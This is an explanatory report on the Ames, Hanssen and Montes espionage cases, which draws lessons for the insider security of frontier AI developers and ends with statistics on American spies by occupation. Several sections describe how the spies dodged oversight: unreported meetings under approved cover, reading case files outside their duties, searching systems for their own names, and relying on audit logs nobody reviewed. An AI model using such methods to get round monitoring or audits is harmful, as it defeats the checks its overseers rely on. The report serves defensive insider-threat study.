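# Spies inside the security function: what the Ames, Hanssen and Montes cases imply for frontier AI developers

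## Who were Ames, Hanssen and Montes, and what posts did they hold?

Aldrich Ames, Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes spied against the United States for years while working for its intelligence agencies. Ames worked for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which gathers intelligence abroad, and sold secrets to the Soviet Union and then Russia from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. Hanssen was an agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which leads the work of catching spies inside the United States, and spied for the same two countries on and off between 1979 and 2001. Montes was an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon. She was already spying for Cuba when she joined in 1985 and continued until her arrest in 2001.

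Their cases bear on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because these companies also have to trust some staff with the means of checking everyone else. Some employees can reach the model weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer. Others run the oversight systems, which are the evaluations, monitors, logs and safeguards the developer uses to check its models and staff. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, and developers use the results to decide on release and safeguards.

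### Some terms

An insider is a person with authorised access who uses it in a way that harms the organisation, deliberately or through carelessness. Ames was careless well before he betrayed the CIA. In 1976, on his way to meet a Soviet source in New York, he left a briefcase of classified papers on a subway train. The FBI recovered it within hours from a Polish émigré who had found it.

"Mole" is a narrower term for an insider who works secretly for a foreign intelligence service over a long period. Ames, Hanssen and Montes were all moles. Edward Lee Howard betrayed CIA operations to the Soviets at about the same time as Ames, but he was not quite a mole. The CIA had dismissed him in 1983, and he apparently first met Soviet officers in January 1985, when he no longer had access and could reveal only what he remembered.

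Counterintelligence is the work of finding and stopping foreign spying, including spying by one's own staff. Much of it concerns the other side's traitors. The CIA and the FBI both had sources inside the Soviet services, and counterintelligence officers had to judge whether each source was genuine or a double agent, someone who pretends to spy for one side while under the other's control. They also had to notice when a source got into trouble and ask why.

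Montes's first government job was at the Department of Justice, where the need-to-know rule meant she could read a classified document only when her duties required it. That was one reason she looked for a different employer.

The security function is the people and systems that grant access, keep logs, watch for misuse and investigate it. In this report, the term also covers the infrastructure and evaluation staff at an AI developer on whom oversight depends. Counterintelligence overlaps with the security function, but at the CIA the two were in different offices. The Office of Security ran background checks and lie-detector tests and kept the security files, while counterintelligence officers worked alongside the people who recruited spies.

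### Aldrich Ames

Ames's father worked in CIA operations, and at sixteen Ames had a summer job at the agency marking classified documents for filing. He became a full-time clerk there in 1962, finished a degree while working, and began training in 1967 as an operations officer, the kind of CIA employee who recruits and manages foreign sources. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), described his postings in Ankara, at headquarters, in New York and in Mexico City. His superiors in the field generally found him better at handling sources others had recruited than at finding new ones.

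In September 1983 the CIA brought Ames back to headquarters as chief of the counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations. The branch reviewed cases involving Soviet sources to check whether they were genuine, had security problems or involved a compromised agent. In this post he could see every CIA operation in the world that involved a Soviet intelligence officer. From March 1984 he also helped a CIA field office in Washington by meeting Soviet embassy officials and assessing them as possible recruits, which gave him an approved reason to be seen with them.

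On 16 April 1985 Ames walked into the Soviet embassy and left an envelope addressed to its senior officer from the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service. He asked for $50,000 and received it a month later. On 13 June, unprompted, he handed over documents that identified more than ten important CIA and FBI sources.

In August and September 1985 he helped to question a KGB defector, and in October he left the branch for language training. From July 1986 to July 1989 he was in Rome, as head of a branch whose work included Soviet operations. He then returned to headquarters, where he headed the Western Europe branch of the Soviet and East European Division for three months and served in the Czechoslovakia branch until August 1990. From October 1990 to August 1991 he worked in the analysis group of the Counterintelligence Center, which the CIA had set up in 1988 to coordinate counterintelligence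 work. He then led a working group on the KGB for three months, and in December 1991 moved to the Counternarcotics Center, where he stayed until his arrest.

FBI agents arrested Ames outside his house in Arlington, Virginia, on 21 February 1994, and his wife Rosario inside it shortly afterwards. Both pleaded guilty that April, and he received a life sentence and she received 63 months. Ames had worked for the CIA for 31 years and spied for nearly nine of them, first for the KGB and from 1991 for its Russian successor, the SVR.

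### Robert Hanssen

Hanssen joined the FBI in January 1976 with a business degree, an accounting qualification and four years in the Chicago police. After two years in Gary, Indiana, he asked to move to New York, and within six months of arriving he had arranged a transfer from a criminal squad to Soviet counterintelligence. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2003) divides his spying into three periods, and he held different posts in each.

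Hanssen's first period of spying began in November 1979, eight months after he joined the counterintelligence squad, when he delivered a package to an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, at a Soviet trade organisation. His bosses in New York had noticed that he was good with computers, which was unusual at the time, and gave him the office's counterintelligence database to manage. He stopped spying in the spring of 1981, when his wife found him in the basement with a GRU message. He did not spy for the next four years, which he spent at FBI headquarters, first in the unit that drew up the intelligence budget and then in the Soviet Analytical Unit, which gave him access to the bureau's most sensitive human sources and technical operations against the Soviet Union.

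Hanssen's second period of spying was the longest and most active. In October 1985, newly in charge of a technical surveillance squad in New York, he wrote to the KGB under an alias and offered his services. Much of what he gave the KGB came from his earlier work in the Soviet Analytical Unit. He returned to that unit as a supervisor in 1987, and later told investigators that the access made the job "overwhelmingly attractive". In 1990 he joined the division that inspects FBI field offices, and in June 1991 he took over programmes meant to stop the Soviets from acquiring scientific and technical information. He broke off contact that December, as the Soviet Union was collapsing.

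He held his highest post during the gap that followed, heading a new headquarters unit on economic espionage, the theft of technology and nuclear proliferation from January 1992. In 1993 he tried to resume spying for the GRU and failed. He managed the unit badly, and in April 1994 the FBI moved him out. In February 1995 the bureau sent him to the State Department as its liaison to the Office of Foreign Missions, which regulates what foreign embassies may do in the United States. He held that job for six years, with a few hours' work a day and nobody supervising him.

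Hanssen began his third period of spying from that post in 1999, writing again to the Russians under his old alias. Late in 2000 the FBI identified him and offered him a senior computer security position at headquarters to lure him to a place where it could watch him more easily. He started in January 2001, and on 18 February agents arrested him just after he left a package at a drop site. He was two months short of mandatory retirement. He pleaded guilty in July 2001 and received a life sentence in May 2002.

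### Ana Montes

Montes entered government in December 1979 as a clerk typist in the Justice Department's Office of Privacy and Information Appeals. She rose to paralegal and helped decide which records the department could release under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request government documents. While working there, she was also a graduate student of Latin American affairs at Johns Hopkins University. A fellow student who was working for Cuba introduced her to a Cuban intelligence officer, and over dinner in New York in December 1984 she agreed to help. By March 1985 she was in Cuba on her first clandestine trip.

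Montes applied to the DIA in June 1985 and started in September as an entry-level employee, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). By her own account, she could not tell a corporal from a colonel. She was already a recruited and trained agent of the Cuban Intelligence Service on her first day. By contrast, Ames had been a full-time CIA employee for 23 years before he approached the Soviets, and Hanssen had been an FBI agent for three.

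It is not settled whether Cuba placed Montes at the DIA. After her arrest, she insisted that she had chosen to work there herself. During plea negotiations in early 2002, however, her lawyer said the Cubans had singled out the DIA for her and helped her apply.

Montes worked as an intelligence analyst at the DIA for sixteen years, first mainly on El Salvador, from 1990 on Nicaragua, and from February 1993 on Cuba. DIA analysts read what all the agencies have collected on a country, then write reports and give briefings on its politics and armed forces. Montes did this for members of Congress, the military and the president-elect of Nicaragua. When Cuba shot down aircraft of Brothers to the Rescue, an exile group, in February 1996, her superiors sent her to the Pentagon for about two weeks as the task force's Cuba expert. She also contributed to the directives that told American agencies what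 to collect from human sources in Cuba. Between 1999 and 2001 she gained access to several special access programmes, projects so sensitive that a top-secret clearance alone is not enough for access.

FBI agents arrested Montes at her workplace on 21 September 2001, ten days after the September 11 attacks. She pleaded guilty in March 2002 to one count of conspiracy to commit espionage, and that October a court sentenced her to 25 years in prison and five years of supervised release. In 2005 the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General gave 2023 as her scheduled release date.

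### Counterintelligence posts and analysis posts

Ames and Hanssen held counterintelligence posts, where their work was to find out who was spying for whom. Montes was a trusted analyst of Cuba at the DIA. She knew a great deal about what the United States knew and planned, but she had no part in running the agency's security, so the label "spies inside the security function" fits her less well than the other two. The next section covers how this difference affected what each of them could do with the job.

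The label needs some care even for Ames and Hanssen. By the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's dates, Ames spied for nearly nine years but spent only about sixteen months of that time in posts with counterintelligence in their name, or nineteen months counting the KGB working group. The first six of those months included the disclosures of June 1985, so this count understates how useful the branch job was to the Soviets. Similarly, Hanssen spent nearly all of his last period of spying, until January 2001, as a liaison officer at another department, with no significant operational duties.

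Neither Ames nor Hanssen decided who got a clearance. The Office of Security investigated Ames's background in February 1983 and gave him a polygraph test in May 1986, as it would have for any officer. When FBI computer specialists found that Hanssen had tried to install password-breaking software, they referred the matter to the bureau's Security Programs Manager. Both men worked in counterintelligence, the part of the system that looks for betrayal and tries to explain it. Hanssen's work on the New York database is perhaps the closest any of the three came to administering systems that held other people's secrets.

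Throughout her career, Montes was subject to security checks and not responsible for them. The DIA's Personnel Security Division decided on her access, the Defense Investigative Service interviewed her, and her supervisors, who sincerely thought well of her, certified each year that they had seen nothing to report. She earned promotions, top ratings and one of the highest awards that the Director of Central Intelligence could give. By contrast, Ames in his last years ranked in the bottom sixth of CIA operations officers at his grade, and the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General called Hanssen a mediocre agent. Montes believed that the DIA could trace what its employees looked up, so she searched its classified systems only for subjects that she could explain as part of her job.

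## What did their posts let them do, and how much was due to weak security?

In principle, a spy in a counterintelligence post has less to worry about than Montes did when she searched the DIA's systems. His work gives him a reason to read about other people's sources, meet foreign officials and ask why an operation failed. He may hear early that his agency is looking for a traitor, and he works among the people who decide how to explain its losses.

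Ames and Hanssen each had most of these advantages at some point, though rarely all at once, and Montes had a few as an analyst. It is harder to say how much the advantages mattered, because the official inquiries into Ames and Hanssen put much of the blame on security so poor that it would have helped a spy in many other jobs.

### Breadth of access

The counterintelligence branch that Ames ran from 1983 had to know about the CIA's Soviet sources to check them. He could also read the agency's plans for operations against the KGB and the GRU. On 13 June 1985 he wrapped between five and seven pounds of cables in plastic bags and carried them out of headquarters. CIA officials told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that they knew of no larger delivery of sensitive documents to the KGB at a single meeting. By autumn 1986 the CIA knew that as many as 30 CIA and FBI operations against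 the Soviets had collapsed or run into trouble. The Soviet authorities eventually executed ten of the sources. Ames later admitted giving away more than a hundred Soviet and East European cases over his time as a spy.

Other CIA employees had access to the same secrets. In 1991 a joint CIA and FBI unit listed 198 CIA employees who had had access to the operations lost in 1985 and 1986. By March 1993 the unit had concluded that the mole must have been able to betray almost every Soviet operation, which pointed to the Soviet and East European Division or to a few jobs on the counterintelligence staff. Ames's branch belonged to that division, which gave him access that few CIA employees had, but he was still one of about 40 people on the unit's final list.

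Some of Ames's later access had nothing to do with counterintelligence. During his three months as head of the Western Europe branch in 1989, he saw nearly all of the division's operations in that region. In 1990 the CIA put him on a promotion panel, which gave him the names and personnel records of every operations officer at one grade.

Hanssen's jobs gave him similarly broad access at the FBI. Managing the New York counterintelligence database gave him access to much of the information passing through the office. The budget unit had to justify the FBI's spending to Congress, so there he saw sensitive material from every part of the Intelligence Division and worked closely with the CIA and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. In the Soviet Analytical Unit he learned who the FBI's best sources were. In October 1985 he wrote to the KGB and named two of them,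 the KGB officers Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov. Ames, who was at the CIA, had already named both men in June, so Hanssen's letter confirmed what the KGB had heard from him. The Soviets executed both officers.

But Hanssen had identified important sources before he held any counterintelligence post. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, while he was on a criminal squad in New York he spent hours in the closed file room, where nobody restricted or monitored access, reading Soviet espionage files he had no need to know about. From them he worked out the identities of some of the FBI's most significant Soviet sources.

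Montes had wide access without any security role. The DIA provides its analysis to the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General judged that she could have found no workplace more valuable to Cuba. She could tell the Cubans what the American military knew about Cuba's armed forces, and possibly warn them of American plans that affected Cuba. Her access was still growing when the FBI arrested her. After the September 11 attacks, the DIA had assigned her to a team that would start work once fighting began in Afghanistan, and the agency's director refused to wait any longer for a decision on her arrest. Ames and Hanssen could tell the Soviets who was spying on them and whom the Americans suspected of spying, while most of what Montes knew concerned American knowledge and plans.

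### Cover for suspicious acts

A CIA officer would normally have had to explain regular lunches with a Soviet diplomat, but Ames had approval for his from the CIA's Washington field office, the FBI and his immediate supervisor. He met Soviet officials under an assumed name and claimed to be an expert on the Soviet Union who worked on the staff that coordinated the intelligence agencies. The first official returned to Moscow after almost a year and suggested that Ames meet Sergey Chuvakhin, an arms control specialist at the embassy, instead.

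Ames used an April 1985 meeting with Chuvakhin to get his letter to the KGB. Chuvakhin thought the meeting was about Soviet-American security, and the CIA thought Ames was assessing Chuvakhin as a possible source. The KGB accepted Ames's offer and kept Chuvakhin as the go-between. The FBI later identified more than 14 meetings between May 1985 and July 1986, at which Ames handed over secrets and usually received between $20,000 and $50,000.

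One CIA official told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that, to keep this cover, Ames had to make the contact look promising enough to continue, but not so promising that another officer would want to take it over. By July 1985 he had stopped filing reports on the meetings. The FBI knew the meetings were continuing and asked the CIA for the reports two or three times, but neither agency pursued the matter. The field office that supervised the contact did not keep Ames's managers at headquarters informed. Senior managers who knew how sensitive his main job was later said they had been unaware of the meetings and would have disapproved.

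Ames's cover for meeting Soviet officials in Washington suited an operations officer more than a counterintelligence officer. CIA employees at headquarters often helped the field office with such meetings, but Ames's counterintelligence job should have made his harder to approve, because the CIA had particular reason to keep someone in that job away from Soviet officials. He used the same method in Rome, where he ran a branch that dealt with Soviet operations and told his superiors that his contact, the embassy official Aleksey Khrenkov, was of limited value. One of his subordinates there searched the office database and concluded that he was not reporting all the meetings, but she did not tell a senior manager.

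The cover also left records that helped identify Ames. In late 1991 the joint unit searched the CIA's computer records and found his old reports on Chuvakhin. In 1992 the FBI found records in its Washington field office of many meetings that he had never reported. The unit then compared the meeting dates with his bank deposits, and many matched. By October 1992 it was fairly sure that Ames was the mole.

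Ames's work also helped him explain a reaction on his May 1986 polygraph test, when he was asked whether a foreign service had ever "pitched" him, meaning tried to recruit him. He said that he had taken part in pitches to other people, that a recent defector might have told the Soviets about him, and that he worried about being approached in Rome. The examiner repeated the questions and passed him. FBI specialists who examined the charts in 1993 thought the CIA had never resolved that reaction, and they also saw signs of deception about the unauthorised disclosure of secrets.

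Hanssen similarly used his computer skills to break into the FBI's computer system while he headed the economic espionage unit between 1992 and 1994. He read sensitive documents about Soviet counterintelligence on the hard drives of colleagues and superiors. He then became nervous and reported the break-in himself, claiming to be revealing a flaw in the bureau's computer security. Nobody questioned him. His reputation with computers and his work protecting secrets probably made the story easier to believe.

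Hanssen's other well-known excuse depended much less on his position. While at the State Department, he told the Security Programs Manager that he needed the password-breaking software on his computer to connect a colour printer. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that he suffered no consequences and that neither his personnel file nor his security file mentioned the episode.

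### Knowledge of how agencies catch spies

Ames's first letter to the KGB depended on knowing which sources the CIA distrusted, which he had learned in the branch. It described two or three Soviets who had offered to work for the CIA but whom the CIA believed to be double agents under KGB control. If the CIA was right, Ames was telling the KGB only about its own people, so he reasoned that the information was almost worthless but would still prove he was a real insider.

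Ames gave away the genuine sources in June 1985 partly to protect himself. Some of them were KGB officers, the people best placed to tell the CIA about him. His fear was reasonable. The CIA identified Howard after a KGB defector, Vitaly Yurchenko, described him in August 1985, and the FBI agents who came to arrest Montes told her they had information from a senior Cuban intelligence official.

The plan went wrong because Ames could not control how the KGB used the names. The KGB arrested so many sources so quickly that by the end of 1985 the CIA's Soviet division could see that Howard alone did not explain the losses. Ames's handlers told him they regretted putting him in this position but that the political leadership had left them little choice.

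Hanssen took a different precaution and never gave the Russians his name, so a Soviet source could hardly betray him. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General accepted that he used his knowledge of the FBI's counterintelligence practices to his advantage, and withholding his name was one of the clearest examples.

Montes was more careful than either of them, although she had never worked in counterintelligence. Guards at the DIA inspected bags at random, so she decided early on never to take a classified document out of the building. She memorised what she read and wrote it down later, or told her Cuban handlers in person.

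Montes's knowledge of security procedures came partly from her old job at the Justice Department. In March 1992 she asked for her own DIA security file under the Privacy Act, which lets people see the records the government holds on them. The agency's security specialists reviewed the file and gave her all the investigative material in it. She photographed the reports and passed them to the Cubans, who were most interested that an employee could get such a file. She claimed she had requested it for purely personal reasons. By the end of 1994 she had also passed two background investigations and a polygraph test.

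### Sight of the investigation

The most obvious advantage of working in counterintelligence is that a spy might see the investigation coming. In August and September 1985 Ames helped to question Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB colonel who had just defected, 20 times, and was sometimes alone with him. Yurchenko could have exposed Ames, who had been working for the KGB since the spring. Ames told his Soviet contacts everything that Yurchenko was saying. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found no evidence that Yurchenko knew about Ames, so Ames's access ended up showing the KGB what the defection had revealed and giving Ames some reassurance.

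From October 1990 Ames worked in the Counterintelligence Center, which also housed the investigators looking for the mole. Some of his new managers already had doubts about him. The centre's deputy chief had mentioned these doubts in vague terms to the head of the analysis group, who needed an operations officer and thought the risk "manageable". After the arrest, officials recognised that the job had given Ames data identifying virtually every double agent operation the United States controlled.

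He seems to have learned much less from it about the hunt. When he took a polygraph test in April 1991, he thought it was routine. The joint unit interviewed him that November, as it did others on its list, and he mentioned twice that he had once left his safe open, against the rules. The safe had held case histories and the combinations of other safes, so he was apparently offering an innocent explanation for the losses, but this seems only to have made the interviewers more suspicious. In March 1993, as the FBI was putting together a team to investigate him, he wrote to the Russians that he had no indication anything was wrong.

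Hanssen saw far more, and between 1985 and 1991 he gave the KGB an FBI study of possible Soviet penetrations, applications for wiretaps and details of an espionage investigation into Felix Bloch, a senior State Department official. In 1991 he knew that the FBI and the CIA were starting a new joint mole hunt, and he broke off contact that December. Investigators were sceptical of his claim that he had stopped out of guilt and after confessing to Catholic priests, because the mole hunt and the fall of the Soviet Union had both just made his exposure more likely. After he failed to win over a GRU officer in 1993, the Russians protested to the American government and the FBI opened an inquiry, which he followed on the bureau's computers.

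At the State Department from 1995, Hanssen had a desktop computer connected to the Automated Case Support system, which held the FBI's case files. It let him read thousands of classified documents he had no need to see. He searched the system for his own name and home address, and for the places where he left packages and signals for the Russians, to check whether the FBI was investigating him.

In the spring of 1999 Hanssen came across the FBI's most important Russian espionage case, the search for a mole who was in fact Hanssen himself. The FBI believed the mole was a CIA officer, and within a day Hanssen had that officer's name. The FBI had not intended to put documents from this investigation on its computer system, because many people worried about the system's security, but poorly trained or careless staff had uploaded them.

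This discovery also helped draw him back into spying. He had been inactive for more than seven years, apart from the failed approach in 1993, and might otherwise have drifted towards retirement. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General gave the discovery and his debts as the two reasons he started again. He said that he wanted to warn the Russians about the investigation and so "save" the CIA officer, and that the case offered the excitement he craved.

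The searches could also have exposed him. The system kept audit logs of who had searched for what, but the FBI reviewed them only after someone had made an allegation. Hanssen ran thousands of improper searches, and he would have struggled to explain why he kept looking up his own address and the sites where he left packages. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded that an audit would have shown he was worth investigating. Headquarters staff with no need to know could easily override the system's restrictions, so his access did not depend on having a current counterintelligence job.

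Montes seems to have seen nothing of the investigation into her until the end. In a 2004 interview she said nobody at the DIA had ever let her know she was under suspicion. She noticed only in the week before her arrest that people were following her, and she said she did not flee because she could not abandon the people she was helping.

### Influence over what the agency believed

Ames's information helped the KGB to mislead the CIA for years. The KGB told some of the sources he had named false stories about why others had disappeared, and it arranged for a source already under arrest to contact someone in the United States as though nothing had happened. In June 1988 a KGB officer gave the CIA an account that blamed the failure of five cases Ames had betrayed on carelessness by the sources or the CIA officers involved. CIA staff disagreed about whether the account was genuine and spent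 time analysing it over the next two years.

Ames was in Rome when most of this happened, so he had no direct part in the CIA's analysis, but he followed it with interest. Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard, had confessed to a relationship with the KGB during his posting at the Moscow embassy, and CIA investigators spent months in 1987 trying to find out whether he had let Soviet officers into the building. That September Ames wrote to the KGB that the Lonetree case would divert attention from his own.

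Soon after he returned from Rome in 1989, Ames offered to set up a group to examine all of the CIA's Soviet cases from a counterintelligence point of view. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence described this as one of several attempts to get better access. If he had led the group, he might also have been able to explain away losses he had caused, and his superiors could have acted on his findings for years without knowing he was a mole. Checks on his access would not have helped much, because he would have needed the files to do the work.

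The FBI squad looking for the mole suspected a CIA officer. It became so committed to this theory that it lost some objectivity, and its managers did not challenge the premises, so Hanssen did not need to mislead the FBI about where the mole was.

Montes's job gave her influence, because policymakers and commanders relied on her to tell them what was happening in Cuba. Many people in the Defense Department called her "Ms. Cuba", some of them grudgingly. Analysts at other agencies thought less of her and found her emotional and unyielding on Latin American affairs, so she had less influence with them.

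One colleague suspected that Montes had used her position to shape opinion. On 23 February 1996 Montes arranged for officials to meet a group from the Center for Defense Information, a Washington think tank, after its visit to Cuba. Cuba shot down the Brothers to the Rescue aircraft the next day, and a representative of the think tank soon told the press that the United States shared the blame. The colleague thought Cuban intelligence had orchestrated these events and that Montes was involved. A DIA agent interviewed Montes and others who knew about the meeting, but could not substantiate the allegation because the others' accounts supported hers.

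Montes said she tried hard not to write or say anything at work that the available intelligence could not support. She had an obvious reason to claim this, but it would also have been sensible, because slanting her reports towards Cuba would have attracted attention, and she was more useful to the Cubans while her superiors trusted her.

### Weak security

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General blamed the FBI's poor counterintelligence programme and deeply flawed internal security for how long Hanssen went uncaught, and denied that he was a "master spy". Much of his conduct supports this. He set up an FBI camera at a site where he exchanged packages with the GRU, and used an FBI telephone line to communicate with the KGB. He deposited much of the KGB's cash in a savings account in his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. In 1991 he suggested that the KGB try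 to recruit his best friend. In 1993 he approached a GRU officer in a garage and said that he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB.

The FBI rarely checked on Hanssen. In 25 years it never gave him a polygraph test or asked him for a financial disclosure form. It reinvestigated his background once, in 1996, but the investigators didn't interview him and had no access to his personnel file, security file or credit reports. He walked out of the building with numbered originals of Top Secret documents. In August 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had reportedly found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer, and the supervisor dismissed the concern.

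Hanssen told investigators that if he had thought the risk of detection was very great, "I would never have done it". He said that a meaningful financial disclosure programme would have deterred him most. A convicted spy has reasons to prefer an explanation that partly blames his employer, and Hanssen also described his interest in espionage as an addiction. He was not weighing risks very carefully when he approached the GRU officer in the garage. But his decision to stop in 1991 and his habit of checking whether the FBI had a file on him both fit what he said.

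Ames took similar advantage of poor security at the CIA. In the late 1970s the agency had introduced random checks on people leaving its buildings, but it soon dropped them because staff found them inconvenient. Ames knew this when he carried the cables out in June 1985. In Rome he filled shopping bags with classified documents, and at the Counternarcotics Center in 1993 he copied files onto floppy disks. When the FBI searched his office there that June, it found about 144 classified documents, most unrelated to his work. Ames said his KGB handlers were amazed at how much he could take.

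Ames's spending was just as visible. Between April 1985 and November 1993 he spent at least $1,397,300, while his take-home pay came to $336,164. A colleague who knew that Ames's wife did not come from a rich family reported his spending in November 1989, and within two months the CIA had learned of three large cash transactions. But it had assigned only one investigator, who left for a two-month training course and then had to follow other leads. The agency did not ask banks and credit card companies for Ames's records until 1992.

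The CIA also missed a chance to move Ames before he began spying. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the counterintelligence staff recommended a less sensitive job for him in February 1985 because he planned to marry a foreign national. The head of operations agreed, but nobody carried out the transfer, and in April Ames walked into the Soviet embassy. He later said he might not have done it if he had known he would face a polygraph the following year. His last one had been in 1976.

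The Montes case is harder to blame entirely on weak controls. The DIA did not yet give applicants polygraph tests when it hired her, and in 1991 it renewed her access despite finding that she had lied on her application. But its bag inspections, and her fear that it could trace her searches, stopped her from taking documents or looking up subjects outside her remit, both of which Hanssen and Ames did freely. The controls probably reduced what she could give to Cuba, especially outside her own field, but she still spied for more than sixteen years.

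### Damage and years undetected

The posts seem to have increased the damage more than they delayed the spies' capture. Ames's most destructive act depended heavily on his job as branch chief, even though others had similar access. In 1992, when he was working at the Counternarcotics Center instead, he complained to the Russians, "My lack of access frustrates me", and said he had to work harder to find material for them. Hanssen's post in the Soviet Analytical Unit added to the damage he did in much the same way.

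By 1999 Hanssen no longer needed such a post, because the case system gave him enough access without one. From a liaison job with almost no duties, he gave the Russians the names of people under investigation for espionage and information on some of the FBI's most significant sources in Russian intelligence. A security post therefore adds little to a spy's access when nearly anyone can read the sensitive files. Strict need-to-know rules make the few people who must still see everything much more valuable to a foreign service, so their posts become relatively more dangerous as general security improves.

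There is less evidence that the posts kept the spies safe for longer. Montes had no security role, yet she spied for longer without a break than Ames or Hanssen. Ames was active for nearly nine years, and Hanssen for about nine, spread over more than two decades. Three cases cannot settle the matter, and the United States probably had fewer genuine sources who could name a Cuban spy than a Soviet one, because the Cuban service had run a highly effective double agent programme against American intelligence until 1987.

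Ames's counterintelligence work protected him mostly indirectly. He left the branch six months after he started spying and remained free for another eight years. During that time the KGB deceived the CIA using the names he had supplied, a lasting benefit of his old post. The post had no connection with the slow inquiry into his money or with the interviews for his 1991 background check, in which one colleague said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy.

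Hanssen's case is less clear. He could see the FBI's investigations, which helped him judge when to stop, and in 1999 he learned from them that the FBI suspected somebody else. But in its search for the spy, the bureau did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees until late 2000, so for most of the time he had little to avoid. If he had not searched the case system, he would probably have gone undetected for just as long, or perhaps longer if he had not started spying again.

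Poor records also helped Hanssen. After the FBI learned in 1986 that the Soviets had arrested Motorin and Martynov, it formed a task force to find out how the KGB had identified them. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General reported that the task force could not establish which FBI employees had known about the two men, because document controls were poor and staff had ignored the need-to-know rule. The CIA, by contrast, could produce its list of 198 names, which it narrowed to 29 people, including Ames, for closer attention. If an organisation keeps good access records, a spy can be easier to find in a post that few people hold.

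### Did the posts tempt the men, or did the men seek the posts?

Hanssen sought out counterintelligence work. He had asked for it in Gary, where there was little of it, before he arranged his transfer in New York. He had loved spy stories since childhood. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General thought his personality when he joined the FBI probably mattered more to his first decision to spy than anything that happened to him there, but it did not conclude that he had joined in order to spy. In his first months in New York, he also learned how easily he could read secret files, and he started spying partly because he believed he could get away with it. The job may have tempted him even though he had sought it.

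Ames already held the post when he first considered espionage. A former colleague from New York had asked for him in April 1983, and by his own account the idea came to him between December 1984 and February 1985, when he was worried about money. His divorce settlement required him to pay his first wife $12,600 in instalments and take on $33,350 of other debts, though he later said that his position had not been truly desperate. He initially planned to take the KGB's money once, for information about its own double agents. The post gave him both the idea and the means, because it let him know about the double agents and meet Soviet officials without raising suspicion.

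Once Ames was spying, he tried to get back to sensitive work. In 1990 he told a supervisor that he found Czechoslovakia too dull and wanted Soviet cases again, and he asked another about becoming deputy head of the CIA's Moscow station. But in 1986 he had moved to Rome, even though the post gave him less access than his job at headquarters. He had asked for it in 1984, before he began spying, and he said the KGB never suggested he try to change the assignment.

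Montes wanted a job that would let her help Nicaragua. Besides applying to the DIA, she applied in 1985 to the Naval Investigative Service, which investigated crime and espionage in the navy, but it turned her down.

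## How often are security staff themselves the insiders?

The Ames and Hanssen cases show that counterintelligence officers can be spies, but not how common this is. Both men are famous because they did so much damage, and any list of the most damaging spies would probably include some counterintelligence officers even if such officers were no more likely to spy than their colleagues.

None of the main American studies counts security staff separately, so they don't settle the question. They do suggest that security staff are a minority of known spies, and that spies in the intelligence agencies don't spy for much longer than others. But both findings are based on publicly known spies, nearly all of whom were caught, and security staff know more than most people about how to avoid being caught.

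### American spies by occupation

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon research office, keeps the longest-running count of American spies. The fourth report in its series, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), covers 209 people who spied or tried to. Most had been convicted. The others had died, fled, received immunity or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, but published sources contained clear evidence against them.

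Herbig sorted the 209 by the kind of work they were doing when they began.

| Job field | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications and intelligence | 25 | 23 | 12 |
| General and technical | 10 | 22 | 11 |
| Scientific and professional | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| Support and administrative | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| Miscellaneous | 3 | 7 | 17 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 |

Counterintelligence officers most likely belong in the first row, which accounts for 60 people, or 29% of the total. But that row covers much more than counterintelligence, and other security staff appear in other rows. An earlier report in the series, *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947–2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), gave guards as an example of general and technical work, along with drivers and food service workers. System administrators have no separate category either.

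A breakdown by agency gives a rough upper limit on the share of spies who worked in counterintelligence. Herbig and Wiskoff recorded whose information each spy took or tried to take in 146 cases. The information belonged to an intelligence agency in 22 cases, to the FBI in four and to more than one federal agency in six. Even if all 32 of these spies had worked in counterintelligence, they would make up only 22% of the total. The real share must be well below that, because the 32 include people like William Kampiles, a junior CIA employee who routed intelligence reports and took a satellite manual with him when he resigned. However, the limit leaves out counterintelligence and security staff in the armed forces, who would appear among the 93 cases involving military information.

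Communications and intelligence staff made up 37% of spies who began before 1980 but 18% of those who began after 1989. Part of the reason for the fall is that the database now includes more leakers, unregistered foreign agents and people who broke export controls. Only 78% of the latest group, roughly 52 people, committed what Herbig calls classic espionage (passing controlled national security information to a foreign government), compared with about 95% of the earlier groups. Even if all twelve communications and intelligence staff in the latest group were among those 52, they would make up only 23% of them, so the change in definition does not explain the whole fall.

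Many of the more recent offenders had no connection with security work. In the latest group, 29 of 67 had no security clearance when they began, and their occupations included pizza parlour clerk, taekwondo instructor and airline gate agent. Across all three periods, 62 people started without a clearance, and they most often got information through an accomplice who had one.

In Herbig and Wiskoff's data, 37 of the 48 spies in communications and intelligence jobs (77%) had volunteered their services, compared with 64% of all the spies. Ames and Hanssen also volunteered. Foreign intelligence services found more of their own recruits in scientific and professional work.

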